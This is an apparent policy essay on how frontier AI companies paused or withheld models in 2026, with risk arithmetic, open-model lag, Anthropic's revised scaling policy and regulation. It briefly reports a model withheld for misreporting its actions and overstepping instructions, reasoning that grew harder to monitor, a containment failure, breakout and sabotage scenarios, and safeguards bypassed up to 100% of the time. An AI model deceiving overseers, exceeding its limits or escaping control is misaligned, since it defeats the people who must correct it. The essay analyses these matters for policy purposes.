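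OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because people couldn't rely on it to follow instructions or to report what it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's framework has no High or Critical level for either fault. OpenAI did release Astra, which had reached the framework's highest level for cybersecurity.

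In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several academics welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford added that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's thought it odd that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed. The comparison is reasonable, but a carmaker has to satisfy a regulator, while OpenAI set its own standard and judged its model against it.

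The gap in OpenAI's product line was short. Outside groups were testing GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of November.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In August, Anthropic presented its guardrails as preventing the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

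ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January and will postpone it again if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety and said that no security incident had prompted it. The decision came 20 days after Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, but Amodei didn't give that as the reason.

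Amodei described two restrictions separately from the six-week delay, which some reports treated as a delay to a finished model's release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which weren't good enough for more capable models. It had also delayed full internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The release pause most resembles a response to a capability threshold, because Anthropic held models back until its safeguards matched their capabilities.

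Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve later models. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The delay seems less significant given METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled in a year. Even if a six-week delay stopped all progress, a year at the new pace, including the delay, would still bring about 1.8 times as much improvement as a year at the old one. Progress won't stop, though, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits.

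*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These moves may slow the company more than the pause on release, because those people will still be missing from model development after January. Investors didn't seem worried, since Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, but rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had also been circulating over the weekend.

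### What "threshold" has meant in practice

| Case | What prompted action | Had a model crossed a threshold? | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Biology tests | Not ruled out | Some answers | No end date |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology tests | Not ruled out | Some answers | No end date |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking ability | Anthropic had no cyber threshold | General access | About two months, until Fable 5 |
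| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Cyber tests | Not ruled out, then established | The model, then its strongest cyber functions | 27 days for the model |
| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber tests | Not ruled out | Some training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | A containment failure | Not the reason | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days |
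| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and overstepping | Not the reason | The whole model | Permanently |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | A wish for better security and alignment | Not the reason given | Pretraining | At least six weeks |

When a model reached a threshold, companies usually added safeguards, limited access or briefly delayed release. OpenAI established only once that a model had crossed a threshold, and it released that model two days later. The only model in the table that a company refused to release at all had failed tests of its behaviour.

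The thresholds may still have worked, because a four-week delay is long enough if suitable safeguards are ready by the end of it. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training, retrain the model's refusals and extend its monitoring, and Astra's refusal rate suggests at least some of this helped.

The weakness is that each company decided for itself when it had done enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, called the summer's pauses a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Most of the decisions in the table were ad hoc. A reader of the two companies' frameworks could have predicted the filters on Opus 4 and the extra security for Astra, but not the restriction on Mythos Preview, the end of GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's six weeks.

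No company has yet faced a threshold whose safeguards would take a year to build. Most of the work done during these delays was engineering that a well-funded company could finish in weeks or months. But keeping a model's reasoning readable enough to monitor is a research problem with no clear completion date. When OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, it reported the finding, continued to investigate and released the model.

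## Whether one company's restraint lowers the risk

While OpenAI and Anthropic held models back in 2026, their competitors kept working. If one company turns an attacker away, the attacker can try another company's model or download one that nobody can switch off. The effect of a delay therefore depends on what other models are available.

### What a model adds

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if the company releases the model minus the expected harm if it doesn't, with everything else as it would otherwise have been. The hard part is deciding what attackers would use if the company didn't release the model.

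In the invented example from earlier sections, ten groups a year try to kill 100,000 people, and a new model without safeguards gives each group a 0.25% chance of success. The model adds either 1,500 expected deaths a year or none, depending on the baseline.

| What attackers would otherwise use | Their chance of success | Expected deaths per year | Deaths the new model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,500 |
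| Today's search tools, with AI summaries | 0.15% | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| A rival's equal model | 0.25% | 2,500 | 0 |

All three answers are correct. The first row measures how much AI has added to the danger, and the last measures what this company would achieve by withholding this model today.

The last row can still mislead. If two companies release equal models on the same day, each can truthfully claim that its model adds no deaths, because the other's is available. Yet together the two models add 1,500 deaths a year. Both companies would have to withdraw their models to prevent those deaths, since one withdrawing alone would prevent none.

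A rival's model is also rarely a perfect substitute. Suppose each company's filters stop 90% of attackers, and the two sets of filters fail independently. Then 10% of attackers get help when one model is on the market and 19% when there are two, so the second company nearly doubles the number even if its model is no more capable. But if the rival's model has no working filters, every attacker already has help and the second model adds nothing.

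Comparing a model with its rivals makes much less sense for loss of control than for misuse. An agent can break out of OpenAI's computers whether or not Google has an equally capable agent. If five companies each run an independent 1% annual risk of such a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 4.9%. If one company cuts its own risk to zero, the chance falls to 3.9%, even if the other four change nothing.

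### How small steps add up

Now suppose that several companies release ten models in turn, and each makes attackers a tenth more likely to succeed than the best model already available does. The first adds 100 expected deaths a year and the tenth adds about 236. Together, the ten raise expected deaths from 1,000 a year to about 2,600.

A company that refused to release any model adding more than 250 deaths a year would approve all ten models. A limit of 1,000 added deaths, measured against a world without AI, would stop the eighth model. This difference is the main argument for a fixed baseline like OpenAI's, which compares every model with the tools of 2021.

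Anthropic relies on a procedural check instead. Williams and Freund explain that its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the Risk Report if the company decides to go ahead partly because competitors' models already pose a similar risk. This forces senior people to consider that argument openly, but it doesn't limit how many times the company can use it.

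### How quickly open models catch up

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. The best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. A full attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the older model.

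The lag extends beyond hacking. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind on biology tasks and refused none of the risky requests in the test. Anthropic believed that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons in April. If so, open models may already be near or past it.

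AISI warned that its results didn't show whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close within about five months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports that the model can build complete working attacks without human help.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.2 scored zero on the second test, which is better evidence of a jump in capability. In a separate day-long trial, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into an attack that could read a visitor's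 files. The researcher in charge spent less than an hour on the trial.

The bigger difference was in safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of those techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if people come to see open ones as dangerous. Independent tests broadly support its account of GLM-5.3's ability but suggest the model is further behind the frontier than Anthropic's account does. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was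 the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it still trailed the leading models. OpenAI had also moved the frontier forward by releasing Astra in early September.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out in October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is short, and victims can rarely tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

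### What a few months buy defenders

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview let selected defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Users aren't protected from a flaw until they install the fix, so the value of a head start depends on how much time is left between then and when attackers get a similar model.

Suppose defenders find 2,000 flaws a month from the day they get access, and every fix takes the same time to reach users. The table shows how many flaws they have closed by the time an equally capable open model appears.

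| Head start | If fixes take two months | If fixes take four months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 16,000 | 12,000 |
| 5 months | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 months | 4,000 | 0 |

In this example, installing fixes two months sooner closes as many flaws as delaying the open model by two months. Anthropic and OpenAI can't delay the open model, because Z.ai decides when to publish it. They may be able to slow imitators a little, since developers can train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, but it is unclear by how much.

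A head start of this length helps much less in biology, where defences take longer to build. There, the leading companies' filters mainly protect the public until someone releases an open model with similar knowledge. For cyberattacks, though, the evidence from Mythos Preview supports the premise that one company's restraint can lower the total risk for a few months, if defenders use that time.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

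Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, rests on a collective-action argument. Two companies may both prefer a joint pause to a race, yet each may prefer racing to pausing alone, so without a binding agreement they race. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

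Anthropic said three things had gone wrong with the old plan. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the policy's higher levels demanded more than one company could do. As an example of the third problem, it cited RAND's top standard for protecting model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers and which RAND itself called "currently not possible".

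Under the new policy, Anthropic remained committed to its existing ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors did. Protection against theft by governments became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they proved more effective at a similar cost.

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, denies that a voluntary pause was ever the main aim. He thinks the biology filters succeeded because they were hard but achievable, whereas meeting the next levels in the time available would have meant halting development, perhaps for years. Staff therefore had a reason to conclude that a model was still below the threshold, which made honest assessment harder.

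He also expects a lone pause today to backfire by making Anthropic look alarmist and making it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. He thinks some rivals would see a pause as an opportunity and wouldn't join one even if Anthropic went first. He accepts that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances but doesn't think he can define them well enough to make a promise.

Critics answer that any company could reason this way. A developer's caution depends on what it does, so one that matches reckless rivals' speed to keep its influence may end up no more cautious than they are. The argument is also weaker for loss of control than for misuse, because if Anthropic paused, it would remove the danger its own models pose, whatever its rivals did. To outweigh that benefit, Anthropic's absence from the frontier would have to make the remaining developers considerably more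 dangerous.

The other complaint is about trust. Some people say Anthropic employees told them the policy bound the company, and that others made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky suspects there is some truth in this but says he has seen few specific examples. A footnote in the old policy did contain an escape clause, which at first applied only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's second version broadened the clause to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund find that Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

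They first reacted negatively to the new policy but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and that admitting this in a Risk Report would attract far less attention than a pause. Because they already doubted that the company would pause, they prefer an open change to a promise that Anthropic would have broken or used the footnote to avoid. They also object that Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

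The charge of broken trust seems largely fair, since a condition in a footnote doesn't excuse leaving people with the wrong idea. The new policy is probably a more accurate guide to how Anthropic will behave. The company has since held models back, most recently in November, but at its own discretion.

### Restraint as an example to others

Amodei gives a different reason why one company's conduct matters, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also credits its first framework with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones.

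The influence on recruits is hard to check, but the spread of frameworks is documented. Competitors can also follow a weaker example, and Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Amodei acknowledges that a company sets a more powerful example when it is ahead, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. The example also has limited reach, as Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows.

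### What the law requires and what companies propose

A law can address the collective-action problem because it binds every developer it covers at once. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Companies that sign the EU Code also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

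In each case the company largely writes the standard it then has to meet. None of these rules stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

They also don't cover many of the models that spread dangerous abilities. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai trained an earlier model, GLM-4.7, with 4.4 × 10^24 operations. GLM-5.3 would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations only if Z.ai had used more than 20 times as many to train it.

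Williams and Freund had argued that if collective action was the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough". He called for mandatory tests covering cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder reports that Anthropic's accompanying proposal would let a government agency block risky models. It would also rate and assign independent evaluators, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one.

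Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) similarly calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft wants governments to have powers that increase with the danger, from demanding more information to restricting a developer's access to computing. It also proposes limits on AI systems that do AI research without meaningful human direction.

Government testing would take the final decision away from the company that profits from the release, but it wouldn't improve the tests. Outside cybersecurity, an official would face the same ambiguous results that Anthropic did and would need a rule for handling them. A test before release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, although Microsoft's limits on autonomous research would apply earlier.

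Amodei's November essay adds the idea of controlling how fast AI develops. Its five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the overall pace of frontier development. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

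Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next, while Anthropic has volunteered to wait 14. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of the time it would accept if its competitors had to wait too, which gives a rough measure of the collective-action problem.

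| Approach | Who decides whether a model is safe enough | Effect on a foreign open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Mostly the developer | Little, if the model falls below the compute threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | Mostly the developer, under regulators' supervision | Depends on whether the developer signs |
| Government testing before release | A public authority | Little, once anyone can download the model elsewhere |
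| A legal speed limit | The law sets the wait | None without an international agreement |
| Societal resilience | Nobody has to | Reduces the harm that the model can do |

### The case for resilience

None of the legal approaches in the table would reliably have stopped GLM-5.3, which is a strong argument for preparing society to withstand dangerous capabilities, whoever releases them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

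They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the technology. On that view, institutions have some time to adapt and should use it to reform.

Institutions can build resilience without proving that a model has crossed a threshold. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup is safer whether an attacker uses Astra, GLM-5.3 or no AI. Microsoft proposes that governments and industry use the period between a breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems at risk. It lists faster repair of software flaws, protection for critical infrastructure and stronger checks on customers who order DNA.

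Slow organisational change is hard to rely on, because defenders are organisations too, and many adapt more slowly than attackers. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of change, resilience may arrive late where people need it most. Restraint by the leading developers would then help by giving slow defenders more time. Resilience also helps less against a model that sabotages work inside the company that built it.

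### Who gains from warnings and rules

Companies that warn about their own products may be advertising them, since calling a model too dangerous for general release implies that it is very capable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race can make AI's dangers worse but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, even if Amodei is sincere.

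In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have led to accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to suit itself. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, though outsiders can't easily verify how much.

A company's stake in a claim is a good reason to check it, and outsiders have checked some of the most important ones. AISI ran its own tests of GPT-6.1 Astra's hacking ability, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had suffered a real break-in. Some warnings also do little for a company's prestige, such as OpenAI's admission that Astra was less honest about its own actions.

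The argument that safety rules entrench large firms has an economic basis, since the same compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. If testing, security and legal work cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 40% for one with sales of $50 million. Companies may also press hardest for the parts of a law that help them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's policy proposal gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on thresholds, measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. Under Anthropic's proposal, Congress could override state law only with a federal regime at least as strict.

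Lawmakers can reduce the burden by exempting smaller firms. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom $20 million would be less than 4% of revenue. But a small company can also publish a dangerous open model, and the exemption would cover it. Applying the rules to any model with a dangerous capability would close that gap, but small developers would then need tests they might not be able to afford. Governments could pay for those tests, as Britain already does for the models that AISI examines.
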